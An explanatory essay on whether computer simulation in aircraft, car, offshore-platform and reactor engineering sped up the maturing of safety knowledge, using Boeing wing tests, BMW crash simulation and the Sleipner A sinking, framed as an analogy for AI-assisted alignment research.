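# Whether computer simulation sped up safety engineering, and what that implies for AI-assisted alignment research

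## What engineering simulations compute and how a safety field matures

Engineering simulation uses a computer program to predict how a physical object will behave before anyone builds it, or under conditions nobody wants to try. Engineers use it to estimate how far a wing will bend, how air flows past a car, how a car body folds in a collision and how hot the fuel in a nuclear reactor gets after a pipe breaks. The methods date from the 1950s and 1960s. Before then, designers relied on hand calculation, which works for simple shapes, and physical tests, which often destroyed the specimen. For some accidents, simulation is the only way to study the whole event. *Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics* (Oberkampf and Trucano, 2002), a review from Sandia National Laboratories, gives as examples the failure of a full-scale reactor containment building and a fire spreading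 through a high-rise office building.

Knowing what a simulation consists of and where it can go wrong helps us judge whether these tools made engineering safe sooner.

### How engineers build a simulation

An engineering simulation starts with equations, most of them older than computers, for the balance of forces and the conservation of mass and energy. For a solid object, the equations relate the load to the stress (the force per unit of area inside the material) and the stress to the deformation. Nobody can solve them exactly by hand for most real shapes, so the analyst divides the object into a mesh, or grid, of small pieces, called elements in a solid and cells in a fluid. The analyst assumes that the unknown quantity varies in some simple way inside each piece, for instance along a straight line, and the program then joins the pieces together. Illinois Institute of Technology's *Finite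 Element Method* explains that accuracy comes from making the elements as small as possible, which produces a large number of equations.

The analyst also has to supply material data (such as how stiff the steel is and when it starts to yield) and conditions at the edges of the model, called boundary conditions (such as where bolts hold the part, what pushes on it and how warm the incoming water is). The program solves all the equations together. If the event unfolds over time, the program solves them again at each of many small time steps. In a crash model with steel elements about 5 millimetres across, a step can last only about a microsecond, because a stress wave must not cross an element within one step. Simulating a tenth of a second of a crash therefore takes more than 100,000 steps.

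Some numbers in a model, such as the friction in a joint, have no firm value from theory or measurement. Engineers calibrate these numbers by running a physical test and adjusting them until the computed result matches. This is useful, but matching the test used for calibration is not a prediction, so engineers need a different test to check whether the model can predict.

### A worked example

*Mesh Convergence and Error Analysis in Finite Element Modeling of Beam Structures* (Urinov, Melikuziyev and colleagues, 2026) uses a case simple enough to have an exact answer. A steel bar 0.5 metres long, 25 millimetres wide and 20 millimetres high is clamped at one end. A load of 2,000 newtons per metre presses down evenly along its whole length, for a total of about the weight of a 100-kilogram person.

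The bending moment (the turning effect of the load) at a distance x from the clamp is M = q(L − x)²/2, where q is the load per metre and L the length. Halfway along, that comes to 2,000 × 0.25²/2 = 62.5 newton-metres. The stress at the surface of the bar is M × c/I, where c is half the height and I = bh³/12 measures how well the cross-section of width b and height h resists bending. The result is 37.5 megapascals (MPa). The finite element program gave these values for the same point:

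| Elements | Length of each | Computed stress | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 mm | 31.25 MPa | 16.7% too low |
| 4 | 125 mm | 35.94 MPa | 4.2% too low |
| 8 | 62.5 mm | 37.11 MPa | 1.0% too low |
| 16 | 31.25 mm | 37.40 MPa | 0.3% too low |

The gap is discretisation error, which comes from cutting a continuous object into pieces. Here the true bending moment follows a curve, but a standard beam element can represent it only as a straight line. At the joint between two elements, the line falls short of the curve by qℓ²/12, where ℓ is the element's length. With ℓ = 0.25 metres, the shortfall is 10.4 newton-metres, a sixth of 62.5. Halving the element length reduces the error to a quarter.

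The same two-element model put the bar's deflection, at a point nearer the clamp, within 1% of the right value. An engineer who checked only the deflection against a laboratory measurement would have accepted the model, even though its stress was wrong by a sixth. Autodesk's *Mesh convergence*, a page from a software manual, states as a general rule that an overly coarse mesh underestimates stress, which is the dangerous direction for an error. A mesh error of this sort contributed to the sinking of the concrete base of the Norwegian oil platform Sleipner A in 1991.

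Real parts have no exact answer to compare with, so analysts refine the mesh until the results stop changing. *Mesh convergence*, from the guide to Abaqus, another commercial program, gives the example of a lug, a fitting with a hole in it. Over four meshes, the stress at the edge of the hole went from 256 to 311, 332 and 345 MPa, and the last mesh took about thirteen times as much computing as the second. At the corner where the lug meets the structure behind it, the stress rose from 312 to 496 MPa and would have kept rising without limit, because the analyst had drawn the corner as perfectly sharp, which makes the theoretical stress there infinite. A real lug probably has a small rounded fillet at that corner, so the analyst has to correct the drawing; more computing power does not fix the error.

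### Three sources of error, and two kinds of checking

So a simulation can be wrong because its equations leave out something that matters. Most flow programs, for example, use an approximate formula for the average effect of turbulent eddies instead of computing every eddy. A simulation can also be wrong because its inputs are wrong, including the geometry (the lug's corner), the material data or the loads. Oberkampf and Trucano write that when the report of an old experiment omits a measurement the model needs, the analyst typically assumes a plausible value, possibly from a handbook. Finally, the program may solve the right equations badly, for which they list five causes: a mesh that is too coarse, time steps that are too long, an iterative calculation that stops too early, rounding, and programming mistakes.

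Verification means checking that a program solves its equations correctly, which is a mathematical question. The beam is a typical test. The NPARC Alliance, whose pages on flow simulation are hosted by NASA, distinguishes verifying a code, which means finding and removing its bugs, from verifying a calculation, which means estimating how accurate one particular run is. A run can be inaccurate even when the code has no bugs, as when the program models the beam with two elements and gives 31.25 MPa.

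Validation is checking a model's predictions against physical measurements. It should come after verification, because errors can cancel. If the analyst of the two-element beam had also overestimated the load by a fifth, the program would have returned 37.5 MPa, exactly matching a test, and a finer mesh would have made the agreement worse.

Even an honest match between a model and measurements covers only the cases tested. Oberkampf and Trucano argue that experiments can disprove a physical model but never prove it correct, and that nobody can demonstrate the accuracy of a non-trivial model for all conditions. Engineers therefore refer to a model's validated range, the conditions under which they have compared it with measurements and found it accurate enough. Predictions outside that range are extrapolations, though they may be good ones.

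Full validation experiments on a complex machine are usually impractical, so the recommended approach is to work towards them in stages. The first stage is experiments on a single physical effect in a simple shape, with careful measurement of everything needed for the model. Next come special-purpose rigs that combine two or three effects, then real subsystems, then the complete machine. The data get worse with each stage, so the most relevant tests, those of the complete machine, provide the poorest measurements. These tests are few, their schedules are tight, and often nobody records the conditions that a modeller would need.

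This matters more for safety than for performance, because manufacturers have plenty of experience with a product in normal use, but accidents happen under hotter, faster or more damaged conditions, for which measurements are scarce. Oberkampf and Trucano also thought practice in their own field lagged well behind the theory. In 2002 they judged the verification testing of fluid-flow programs "severely inadequate" and noted that researchers typically declared a model validated when its curve generally agreed with the data on a graph. Engineering societies have since published more formal procedures.

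### Where the four families came from

**Finite element analysis** computes stresses and deformations by dividing a structure into many small pieces and solving the equations of mechanics on them together. It came out of aircraft work at Boeing, which wanted to better predict flutter, a vibration that draws energy from the passing air and can destroy a wing. *An Historical Perspective on Boeing's Influence on Dynamic Structural Analysis Numerical Simulation* (Castro, 2016) reprints the recollections of Ray Clough, a Berkeley professor who spent the summer of 1952 at Boeing trying to represent a delta wing as a set of beams. The results were very disappointing. The next summer his supervisor, Jon Turner, suggested using flat plates joined at their corners. The vibrations computed with triangular plates agreed rather well with those of a model wing in the laboratory, and the agreement improved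 as the plates got smaller.

That makes 1953 a fair date for the first industrial use, though the paper didn't appear until 1956 and Clough didn't name the method until 1960. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) credits Turner with persuading Boeing to commit computers and software to the method, a milestone in its acceptance elsewhere. Civil engineers soon adopted it too. Clough and Wilson (1999), in *Early Finite Element Research at Berkeley*, name Norfork Dam as the first real application of their program. The dam had a vertical crack near the middle of its section, and the US Army Corps of Engineers needed to know whether it was still safe. The analysis, which they presented in 1962, indicated that it was. During the project a sceptical colleague, Karl Pister, challenged Clough to solve a textbook problem, a plate with an elliptical hole. The largest error was at the point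 of highest stress, where the program gave 564 and theory gave 700, so the result was about a fifth too low, again in the unsafe direction.

**Computational fluid dynamics (CFD)** computes the flow of air or liquid by solving approximate equations of motion on a grid. Industry began using it in the 1960s, at first with simplified equations that ignored friction in the fluid, and designers added more of the physics as computers improved. Validation needs both modellers and experimenters, but Oberkampf and Trucano write that the two groups, at least in the United States, were often adversaries and cooperated too little. They recall a 1975 article called "Computers versus Wind Tunnels".

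**Crash simulation** applies finite elements to metal that folds, tears and collides with itself within a tenth of a second. Car engineers in the 1970s had weight-and-spring models, but they had to crush real components in a laboratory to learn how each spring should behave. In May 1978 the software company ESI showed a meeting of engineers in Stuttgart a simulation of a fighter plane crashing into a nuclear power plant. German carmakers saw that the method could be useful to them and simulated single components, then half a car body. By 1986 their joint project had simulated the frontal impact of a complete car in an overnight run.

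**Reactor codes** compute temperatures, pressures and coolant flow in a nuclear plant during an accident. A typical code treats the plant as a network of connected volumes and tracks the water, steam and heat passing between them. It uses formulas that researchers fitted to experiments for boiling and other processes too fine to compute. In the mid-1960s, American laboratories wrote the first programs for the loss of coolant through a broken pipe. Such calculations became part of US licensing rules in the 1970s.

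### What "faster" can mean

Maturation is the time a field takes from first encountering a hazard to predicting and preventing it reliably. Clough's two summers are a small part of such a history. Boeing already had measurements from a test wing that disagreed with the beam model, which showed that the model was inadequate. Laboratory tests then gave engineers grounds to trust the new model, so physical testing mattered as well as computing.

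People who say that simulation made engineering faster may mean any of three things. One is a shorter design cycle. In *Crash FE Simulation in the Design Process*, Roth, Chamoret and colleagues describe a carmaker's software for defining a new body style within four weeks, and an industry ambition to build a single prototype that is good the first time. They also report that a typical crash computation takes the same time from year to year, even as computers improve, because engineers use the extra power for finer meshes and more parts.

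Another meaning is an earlier fall in harm, such as fewer road deaths or collapsed structures. The public cares about this, but it is hard to credit to any one tool, since seat belts, better roads and stricter laws also save lives. The last meaning is earlier reliable knowledge of how things fail. Norfork Dam is a plausible case, because the Corps of Engineers got an answer about a cracked dam from the calculation, without waiting to see what the dam did.

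One of these can improve without the others. A carmaker might halve its design time and use the time saved to make a car's body lighter while still passing the same crash test, without making anyone safer. Or engineers might understand a failure years before a regulator acts on it.

This distinction is the main reason to ask the question about artificial intelligence. Alignment research is research on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Some people in the field hope that AI systems will soon do much of this research themselves, fitting decades of work into a few years. Engineering simulation is an older case of computers taking over a large share of the intellectual work in safety, with some seventy years of results to examine. If AI systems produced alignment papers ten times as fast, the cycle would be shorter, but people would not necessarily learn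 ten times sooner how an advanced AI system fails, which is what matters.

Three views of the engineering record are worth testing. The first is that simulation brought safety knowledge to maturity sooner, because engineers could examine many more designs and failures than they could build and break. The second is that simulation mainly moved the remaining risk out of the hardware and into models that nobody had properly checked. The third is that physical experiments limited how fast safety knowledge matured, because engineers could trust a model only once they had the tests to support it. Few authors have framed the question this way, so these views are reconstructed from what practitioners, regulators and critics have said about their own fields. More than one view could be right, since the first could hold for cars and the third for reactors.

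## The case that simulation shortened the work

Aircraft and car makers are the most confident that simulation shortened the work. They say it lets engineers examine more designs and drop bad ones early, so that the first physical test is of a design that already works. Physical tests come late, when changes cost the most. Nearly all the evidence comes from these companies or from firms that sell them software, and most of it consists of counts of tests, prototypes or computer runs.

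### Boeing's wings

Wing designers used to work by "cut and try", which meant building a scale model, measuring its lift and drag in a wind tunnel, changing the shape and testing again. *Validation and Minimizing CFD Uncertainty for Commercial Aircraft Applications* (Tinoco, 2009), a talk by a Boeing aerodynamicist, charted how many wings the company tested for its new airliners between about 1980 and 2005. Boeing tested 77 for the 767, and the next counts on the chart are 38, 18, 11 and, for the 787, 11. *Contributions of CFD to the 787* (Ball, 2008) presented the same chart to a meeting of supercomputer users under the caption "Less testing, lower cost, better products". It added the number of computational fluid dynamics (CFD) runs, which rose to 4 times and then 60 times the base level.

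Boeing's press office gave different numbers while the company was developing the 787, then called the 7E7. In one press release, programme head Mike Bair recalled testing "more than 50" wing configurations for the 767 and expected to test no more than a dozen for the new aircraft. A second release put the 767 figure at "as many as 60". The chart's 77 fits the first statement but not the second, so the company was probably counting in more than one way. Whichever count is right, the number of wings tested fell by a factor of between four and seven.

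The number of wings dropped by 86%, but Tinoco's chart puts the reduction in wind tunnel testing for settling the aircraft's outer shape at 50%. Boeing still expected to use more than 15,000 hours of tunnel time on the 7E7.

*The Impact of Computational Fluid Dynamics On Commercial Aircraft Development*, an earlier talk by Ball (2003), helps explain the difference. Ball described the choice between computer and wind tunnel as a trade between the cost of the first result and the cost of later ones. A tunnel test needs a physical model, which took Boeing nearly four months to build, but engineers can then take readings at many speeds and angles for little extra money. CFD needs no physical model, but every new flight condition requires another run. CFD is therefore cheaper for comparing many shapes at a few conditions, while the tunnel is cheaper for measuring one shape at thousands of conditions.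 Choosing a wing is mostly a matter of comparing shapes, so CFD replaced tunnel tests there.

Something similar happened with nacelles, the housings around the engines. Ball put the cost of testing each nacelle configuration in the wind tunnel at $150,000. Boeing designed the last two engine installations on his chart using only CFD.

### What CFD let designers do

Besides helping engineers screen designs, CFD gave them new ways to design. Tinoco attributes its adoption to "desperation." In the 1980s, Boeing's designers could not meet their goals for cruise drag by trial and error, so they turned to inverse design.

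An airliner cruises at about four-fifths of the speed of sound or a little more. The air speeds up over the top of the wing, becomes supersonic and then slows abruptly at a shock wave, which adds drag. An experienced aerodynamicist can sketch a front-to-back pressure pattern that would keep the shock weak, but can't tell by eye what wing shape would produce it. In inverse design, the designer gives a program the desired pressures and a trial shape. The program computes the flow around that shape, adjusts the surface where the computed pressures differ from the desired ones, and repeats until they match. A wind tunnel can't go from pressures to a shape, since it can only measure a shape that somebody has already built. Boeing used inverse design on the 777 and the 737 Next Generation.

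In the 1990s inverse design also fell short on a four-engine aircraft, and Boeing moved to optimisation, in which the program varies the shape to find the lowest drag, often at several flight conditions at once and within limits the designer sets, such as a minimum thickness. Boeing used it on the 787 and the 747-8. Each method required a more accurate model than the last. Inverse design needs accurate pressures, while optimisation needs accurate differences in drag between almost identical shapes.

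The wings also got better. According to a caption on Boeing's chart, one aircraft, evidently the 777, had a wing that was 21% thicker and also faster than the technology of the 757 and 767. A thicker wing can be lighter for the same strength, but it normally has more drag near the speed of sound. If Boeing had used CFD only to save money on tunnel tests, we would expect the same wings at a lower cost. Better wings from fewer tests suggest that its designers were learning faster.

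Cruise was a good place to start using simulation. In normal cruise, the air follows the surface of the wing, and friction matters mainly in a thin layer next to it. Boeing's TRANAIR program therefore computes most of the flow without friction and couples it to a separate calculation for the thin layer. TRANAIR was fast enough that engineers ran it tens of thousands of times a year, while they ran each of the company's more complete programs thousands of times. An airliner also burns most of its fuel in cruise, so customers care about small improvements there. Near a stall or in a steep dive, the flow breaks away from the wing and the predictions become much less dependable.

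Most comparisons between CFD and measurements come after the measurements, when modellers know what answer they should get. Tinoco describes an exception from a 2006 workshop, where several groups computed how much a fairing where the wing meets the body would change the drag of a standard aircraft model. NASA did not test the two shapes until October 2007. The groups' answers disagreed, although they all used codes "that are considered validated". Tinoco then removed the answers that included a large pocket of separated air and odd pressures on the wing. The remaining predictions agreed with NASA's later measurements.

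This is good evidence because the filtering also came before the test. But the filtering depended on people who had seen enough real wings to recognise an odd pressure pattern. In his 2008 talk, Ball asked where "gut feel" will come from when engineers do more simulation and less testing. A company may be able to cut its testing this much partly because its senior staff learned their trade in the wind tunnel. If so, the next generation won't get the same results from the same software.

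### From one Polo to thousands of crashes a week

NAFEMS, an association for engineering simulation, presents crash analysis as one of the best examples of using simulation to improve a physical product. The German carmakers' joint project used a Volkswagen Polo for its first full-car simulation, which Haug, Scharnhorst and DuBois published in November 1986. *Some Examples of Numerical Simulation in Vehicle Safety Development* (Kaiser, 1992) describes later simulations of side impacts, collisions between two cars and frontal impacts on only half the car's width, as well as a finite element model of a crash-test dummy.

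Kaiser explained this work by saying that carmakers had less and less time to develop a new car, which forced them to study its crash behaviour in the concept phase. Tinoco lists market pressure for shorter development as a reason why Boeing extended CFD to new uses. In both accounts, schedule pressure encouraged the use of simulation, which is the reverse of the usual claim. So when short schedules and heavy use of simulation appear together, we can't assume that the simulation caused the short schedules. Managers may have cut the schedule first and left engineers to find a way of meeting it. In that case, the weaker claim that simulation made the shorter schedule workable would still hold.

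The number of crash simulations has grown enormously since the Polo. Garcke reports in *Data Science and Management in Virtual Product Development* that carmakers typically run more than 10,000 a week. He is a mathematician at the University of Bonn who works on tools for analysing such data, so a large number helps his case. BMW Group (2026) gives a vaguer figure of "thousands" a week, in an announcement about using artificial intelligence to analyse the results. BMW Group's *Hybrid homologation of the future* (2026) says that engineers ran about 90,000 simulations for the latest 7 Series. If that work took four years, it comes to about 430 a week for one model. A company developing many models at once could well run thousands, so the figures are at least consistent with each other.

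A carmaker that runs 10,000 simulations a week is examining fewer than 10,000 designs, because engineers run each design through many load cases, which are the different collisions it has to withstand, and may repeat a run after a small change to one bracket. Markus Biewendt, Volkswagen's head of vehicle safety, told Grant (2021), in *VW to eliminate prototypes from crash testing*, that simulation had saved some prototypes over the years, but that load cases, complexity and demand had all grown. *Facing Future Challenges in Crash Simulation Engineering*, a conference paper about Porsche, describes the same growth and warns that the complexity can distract engineers from developing the car. Some of the extra simulation has therefore gone into answering more questions about each car, which is good for safety but doesn't shorten the programme.

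For *The impact of crash simulation on productivity and problem-solving in automotive R&D* (2006), Spethmann, Thomke and Herstatt conducted 29 interviews with experts from all the major German carmakers and from American universities. They divided some 35 years of crash simulation into five phases and found that each brought a profound change, either in productivity or in the ability to solve problems. The journal version, *Crash simulation evolution and its impact on R&D in the automotive applications* (2009), uses the same five phases.

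This evidence supports the first view more directly than a count of simulation runs does. If simulation had only replaced tests, we would expect only productivity to change. The benefits also came in steps, rather than all at once when a company bought its first program. But interviews record what experts believe about their own field, and many of these experts had presumably built their careers on crash simulation. Interviews also can't show how the same company would have fared without it.

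### Finding problems earlier

The business researchers Thomke and Fujimoto give the most careful account of how simulation could save time, in *Shortening Product Development Time through 'Front-Loading' Problem-Solving* (1998). They use "front-loading" to mean finding and solving problems in the earlier phases of development. Suppose a car's front rails buckle the wrong way in a collision. If engineers discover this while the car is still a drawing, they only have to change the drawing, but once the factory has made the steel dies that press the rails, they also have to change the dies and perhaps several neighbouring parts.

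Thomke and Fujimoto describe two ways to discover problems earlier. Engineers can carry knowledge from project to project, for example by writing down after each one what went wrong, or they can use technology to design, test and correct in faster cycles. Their later article, *The effect of “front-loading” problem-solving on product development performance*, recommends combining fast methods such as simulation with late physical prototypes, which are slower but usually closer to reality. Their field study at Toyota found that a systematic effort had moved problem-solving to earlier stages. Carrying knowledge between projects doesn't require a computer, so we can't credit all of Toyota's improvement to simulation.

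The speed of the loop matters because engineers often have to make corrections one after another. They may fix the rails and only then see that the load now goes into the floor. Extra workers can't shorten this serial time, because each step depends on the result of the one before. If ten successive changes to a wing each had to wait nearly four months for a new wind-tunnel model, the series would take more than three years. BMW says a complex crash simulation takes around 30 hours on roughly 300 processors, so ten in a row would take less than two weeks of computing, plus the time engineers need to study the results.

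In his 2003 talk, Ball gave the formula for the limit for computers: total time = serial time + (parallel time ÷ number of processors). His example was a job of 11 units of time. If 1 unit is serial and 10 are parallel, 100 processors cut the total to 1.1. If 10 units are serial and 1 is parallel, they cut it only to 10.01. A development programme should behave similarly. Simulation helps a great deal if waiting for hardware takes up most of the schedule, and very little if the schedule is mostly decisions, toolmaking and final tests.

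In *Capturing the Real Value of Innovation Tools* (MIT Sloan Management Review), Thomke later compared these ideas with data from 72 car projects in the United States, Europe and Japan between 1980 and 1999. The results suggest that better software alone is not enough. The number of physical prototypes per project did not fall significantly overall. Western carmakers had more advanced design tools and more detailed crash models than their Japanese competitors, but they built at least as many prototypes and took longer to develop a car.

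Part of the reason was that engineers who had learned from physical tests distrusted the simulations and built extra prototypes to check them. Managers had paid for more simulation expecting to save on prototypes. Thomke thinks the engineers were sometimes justified, because some simulations were poor substitutes for physical tests, but he considers much of the extra crash testing a waste. He also suggests that stricter safety rules may have required more tests, so that carmakers would have needed even more prototypes without simulation, or that the savings may have come just after his data ended.

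Simulating early seems to have helped. Some Japanese companies ran their first crash simulations only months after starting on the vehicle's layout, with models that were probably far from perfect. Their non-Japanese competitors began simulating months later. The companies that simulated early also got physical prototypes to their engineers sooner, so they could use both while the design was still easy to change. This is the best independent evidence on cars, since Thomke was comparing companies rather than selling software. It supports a qualified version of the first view, that simulation can speed up learning, but mainly in companies that reorganise their work around it.

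### BMW's cars without crash prototypes

BMW went furthest in removing the physical tests. An earlier BMW 3 Series had required 130 full-scale prototypes at $350,000 each, or about $45 million in total, according to Robert Ryan, a software executive quoted in WardsAuto. Ryan's company sold virtual prototyping, and BMW used the prototypes for all kinds of testing, so the figure isn't a baseline for crash tests alone.

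According to Norris, writing for NAFEMS, BMW had taken the lead by 2000 in developing crash simulations accurate enough to replace physical tests. To manage the results, the company also introduced a system that automatically recorded which data files each simulation had used. Unlike a physical test, where all the parts belong to the same car, a simulation can combine a new door design with last month's floor design and still produce a convincing result.

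SIMULIA's *Predictive Crashworthiness Simulation in a Virtual Design Process without Hardware Testing* describes the new process, in which BMW's engineers would get their first physical crash test results only after the company had made the tools for series production, when changes are extremely expensive. They would have no early tests of the new car to calibrate their models against, so the models had to predict crash results without that calibration.

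The first car BMW developed this way was the 6 Series Gran Coupé, which went on sale in 2012. *Moving Towards Zero-Prototyping for Automotive Passive Safety*, a customer story from SIMULIA's owner, Dassault Systèmes, reports that engineers did several rounds of virtual design, predicted that the car would meet all its targets and moved straight to production tooling. When they crash-tested early production cars, the results closely matched the predictions.

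Both accounts of the process come from the seller of the software, which would be unlikely to publish a customer story about a failed prediction. Still, the claim is fairly specific, and BMW risked the cost of its production tools on the simulations, which suggests that it trusted them. Dassault Systèmes also reasonably points out that the prototypes BMW gave up only approximate the cars that leave the factory, because workers assemble them by hand with temporary tools. Crashing a prototype therefore doesn't tell engineers exactly how the production car will behave.

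If Norris is right about 2000, BMW had simulation methods it considered good enough about twelve years before the first car that relied on them fully. BMW says it has spent around twenty years refining its simulations, which began as a rough tool for comparing designs, and checking them against physical tests. German authorities now accept them in place of certain physical approval tests. So BMW dropped the prototypes from one car's programme only after many earlier programmes had supplied the measurements for checking the simulations. Any estimate of the time simulation saved on the Gran Coupé should subtract a share of the time spent on that earlier testing.

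### Do fewer tests mean safer products?

None of these figures measures safety. Boeing counted wings, and it was mainly trying to reduce drag. BMW counted simulations and prototypes. In *Methoden und Prozesse zur Kostensenkung*, Schulte-Frankenfeld, Brass and Pieck, engineers at the German car builder Karmann, call the improvements in design quality and safety unmistakable but difficult to quantify. The biggest savings they identify come from removing whole series of prototypes and shortening development.

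Boeing's press releases do connect simulation to safety. Bair credited both CFD and wind tunnel testing for the company's confidence in the safety of its first aircraft, but he offered no measurement to support this. The wing counts are weak evidence about safety either way, because the wings that Boeing stopped testing were mostly candidates that would never have flown. Boeing kept the tunnel tests for icing and flutter, which do bear on safety, on the schedule.

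People who hold the first view can reasonably reply that examining more designs and accidents matters for safety in itself. A carmaker that relies on prototypes can afford to test only a few kinds of collision and has to hope that the car does well in the others. With simulation, its engineers can move the barrier slightly, change the speed or put a smaller person in the seat. Boeing's engineers used some of their extra capacity in a similar way. Tinoco's list of CFD work on the 787 includes icing, flutter, fire suppression and control-surface failures, as well as drag.

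A simple calculation supports this reply. Suppose a car has a hidden weakness, and each collision that engineers examine has a probability p of exposing it, independently of the others. The chance of finding the weakness in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1%, ten crash tests would find it about 10% of the time, while 500 simulations would find it more than 99% of the time. Even if the simulations were considerably worse than real tests, with p at only 0.5%, 500 of them would still find the weakness about 92% of the time. If weaknesses come to light this way, a carmaker running thousands of simulations a week should find many of them before it sells the car, years before accident reports would have revealed them.

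The calculation depends on the attempts being independent, but simulations that share a model also share its errors. BMW's earlier crash models left out local failures, such as tearing metal and breaking spot welds. In a frontal collision on one side of the car, such a model made the firewall (the wall between the engine and the passengers) about 30% stiffer than a model that included those failures, so engineers would have expected too little intrusion into the cabin. Running the old model 500 times with different speeds and barriers would have repeated the mistake in every run. Engineers checked the improved modelling against physical experiments, including one in which a hydraulic machine slowly pushed into the post between a car's doors until the post failed completely.

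## The case that simulation moved the risk into the models

The second view starts from the kind of error that every run shares, like the over-stiff firewall in BMW's older crash models. Its proponents accept that simulation let engineers examine more designs, but they worry about what engineers did with the confidence this gave them.

Engineers have long made structures stronger than their calculations require. The factor of safety is the strength of a part divided by the load it has to carry. Some of the extra strength covers bad luck, such as a weak batch of concrete, and some covers ignorance. Suppose a designer can estimate the force on a wall only to within a factor of two, and so makes the wall twice as strong as the estimate requires. A program that seems accurate to within 10% lets the designer remove most of the extra concrete. If the program is as accurate as it seems, the thinner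 wall is about as safe as the old one, and cheaper. But if the true force is nearly twice the computed one, the thinner wall breaks, because it no longer has the extra strength that would have covered the program's error.

### The sinking of Sleipner A

The standard example is Sleipner A, a gas platform that Norwegian Contractors was building for Statoil, Norway's state oil company. Its concrete base was 110 metres high and made up of 24 hollow cells, four of which extended upwards as shafts to carry the deck. To fit the deck, the crew lets water into the floating base until it is almost submerged, floats the deck over it, then pumps the water out so that the base rises and lifts the deck. During this operation the base sits about 20 metres deeper than it will in service, and its walls are under the highest water pressure they will ever have to withstand.

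Designers of such a base can't simply add concrete. *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) explains that a base with very thick walls won't float, or won't stay upright under tow, so designers accept rather low factors of safety and rely on careful calculation. The designers of Sleipner A specified outer cell walls 490 millimetres thick rather than 500, which suggests how precise they believed their calculations to be.

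On 23 August 1991 the crew was lowering the base into the Gandsfjord, near Stavanger, to test it before fitting the deck. When the base was about 5 metres short of the planned depth, they heard a loud bang. Almost 1,000 tonnes of water a minute poured into one of the shafts, far more than the pumps could handle. The base sank about 18 minutes later and imploded on the way down. It had cost about $180 million, and Collins and colleagues put the total loss at about $700 million.

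All 22 people on board escaped without injury, according to *Sleipner A GBS*, Lindberg's history from the Norwegian Petroleum Museum. The trade journal OGJ had reported the same ten days after the sinking, in *Substructure Sinking May Delay Sleipner Gas* (1991). The website Bad.Technology wrongly states in *Sleipner A* that one worker died. *Resonating Cultures* (Wackers, 2004), a study that drew on both companies' internal investigations, adds that Norway held no public inquiry because nobody had died and the sinking had done no environmental damage.

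### How the computed force came out at half its true value

The failure began in a tricell, a small triangular gap where the straight inner walls of the cells met. The tricells were open at the top, so once the cells were submerged, they filled with water that pushed outwards on their walls.

The designers had divided the whole base into 23,000 finite elements to calculate the forces in its walls. OGJ's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991) reports that Statoil's investigators concluded the calculated shear force in the area that failed was only 53% of the correct value. Shear force tends to slide one slice of a wall past the next. Other accounts give a similar error, with the calculated force about 45% too low.

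An engineer could have calculated this force by hand. The water presses evenly along the wall, and the wall is the same at both ends, so each end carries half the load. The shear force at each end is V = pL/2, where p is the pressure and L is the length of the wall between its supports. NAFEMS's *The Sleipner Incident* (2016) sets this as an exercise, using a simplified tricell whose wall spans 5 metres. At a depth of 65 metres the water pressure is about 0.65 megapascals, so each metre of the wall's height carries about 1.6 million newtons at each end, the weight of about 160 tonnes. This result doesn't depend on the concrete's stiffness or on any mesh.

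The program missed it partly because computers of the time could handle the whole base only with a coarse mesh. The elements near the tricells were also skewed rather than rectangular. A finite element program calculates stresses at points inside each element. The shear force in this wall is highest at the very end and falls steadily to zero in the middle, so halfway between the two it is only half the maximum. An analyst who takes a correct stress at that point for the highest in the wall therefore underestimates it by half. With rectangular elements, the analyst can extend the straight line to the end of the wall to get the right answer. With skewed elements like those on Sleipner, the calculated stresses are themselves wrong. In NAFEMS's reconstruction, the force at the centre of such an element was off by about 48%, or 62% if the analyst took it for the maximum.

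The same program also computes the forces at the corners where elements join. In the reconstruction, these forces gave exactly the right shear force even on the coarsest mesh. So the engineers could probably have gotten a better answer without a bigger computer by using a different part of the output.

The engineers did check results by hand, but at locations selected by software. Collins and colleagues describe a program that examined several thousand locations under several hundred combinations of loads and flagged the critical ones for engineers to look at. It didn't flag the ends of the tricell walls because the analysis had underestimated the force there. This is the best evidence in the case for the second view, because the human check depended on the model it was supposed to check.

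### The wall was also weaker than the designers thought

The designers also got the strength of the wall wrong. They used a formula from the Norwegian concrete code of 1977, which overestimated how much the compression in a wall helps it to resist shear. By that formula, the wall would have failed under a head of 120 metres of water, but it failed at about 65 metres. Selby, Vecchio and Collins (1997), in *The Failure of an Offshore Platform*, called the similar rules in the American code "very unconservative".

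The true force was about 1.9 times the computed one, and the computed strength was about 1.8 times the true one. Together, the two errors made the wall look roughly three and a half times as safe as it was, which was more than the intended safety factor of 1.5 could cover.

These figures also suggest that an engineer who calculated the force correctly by hand and put it into the code formula might still have left the wall as it was. The wall had to withstand a head of 70 metres, or 105 metres with the factor of safety, and the formula gave 120, so the wall would apparently have passed. Statoil's investigators likewise said that correct forces would not have produced a correct design, but their reason was that the joint between the walls needed its own detailed analysis, which nobody had done. NAFEMS says that a hand calculation would have been sufficient, which is true of the force but perhaps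 not of the design. The hand calculation would mainly have helped by showing that the ends of the wall carried a very large force and deserved a closer look.

The other weakness was the steel inside the wall. The stirrups, thin steel links that run through the thickness of a wall and help it resist shear, stopped just below the place where the tricell walls failed. Steel bars with plates on their ends crossed the joint, but they were only about a metre long. Collins and colleagues calculated that extending the stirrups upwards, or making the bars half a metre longer, would have let the wall carry about another 20 metres of water. That would probably have been enough for the base to survive the deck-mating, though with much less margin than the rules required.

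Concrete also has a size effect. A thick wall without stirrups fails in shear at a lower stress than a small laboratory beam of the same concrete, and one later estimate is that the effect reduced the tricell wall's strength by about 40%. Researchers derived the usual code formulas largely from tests on small beams, so designers who used them for an oil platform were extrapolating, whether they worked with a computer or a slide rule.

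Collins and Vecchio had worked out much of this with finite elements. The first run of their program at the University of Toronto predicted failure at 62 metres, against the estimated 65. They knew the answer in advance, and the firm that had designed the platform was paying them. But their program rested on some 25 years of research, including experiments on reinforced concrete in specially built test rigs. Norwegian Contractors commissioned full-scale physical tests of eight sections, which confirmed the cause. Sleipner is therefore poor evidence against finite elements as such, because the method gave a good answer when people had checked the material model behind it, rather than trusting a coarse mesh and a poor formula.

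### A replacement designed by hand

Statoil had promised gas to European buyers from 1 October 1993, and each day of lost production would cost perhaps $1 million. Finding and correcting all the flaws in the design software looked like a major task. The engineers therefore went back to the slide-rule methods used for the first platforms in the series some twenty years earlier. By the time new computer results were ready, they had designed the whole base by hand and the contractor had built most of it.

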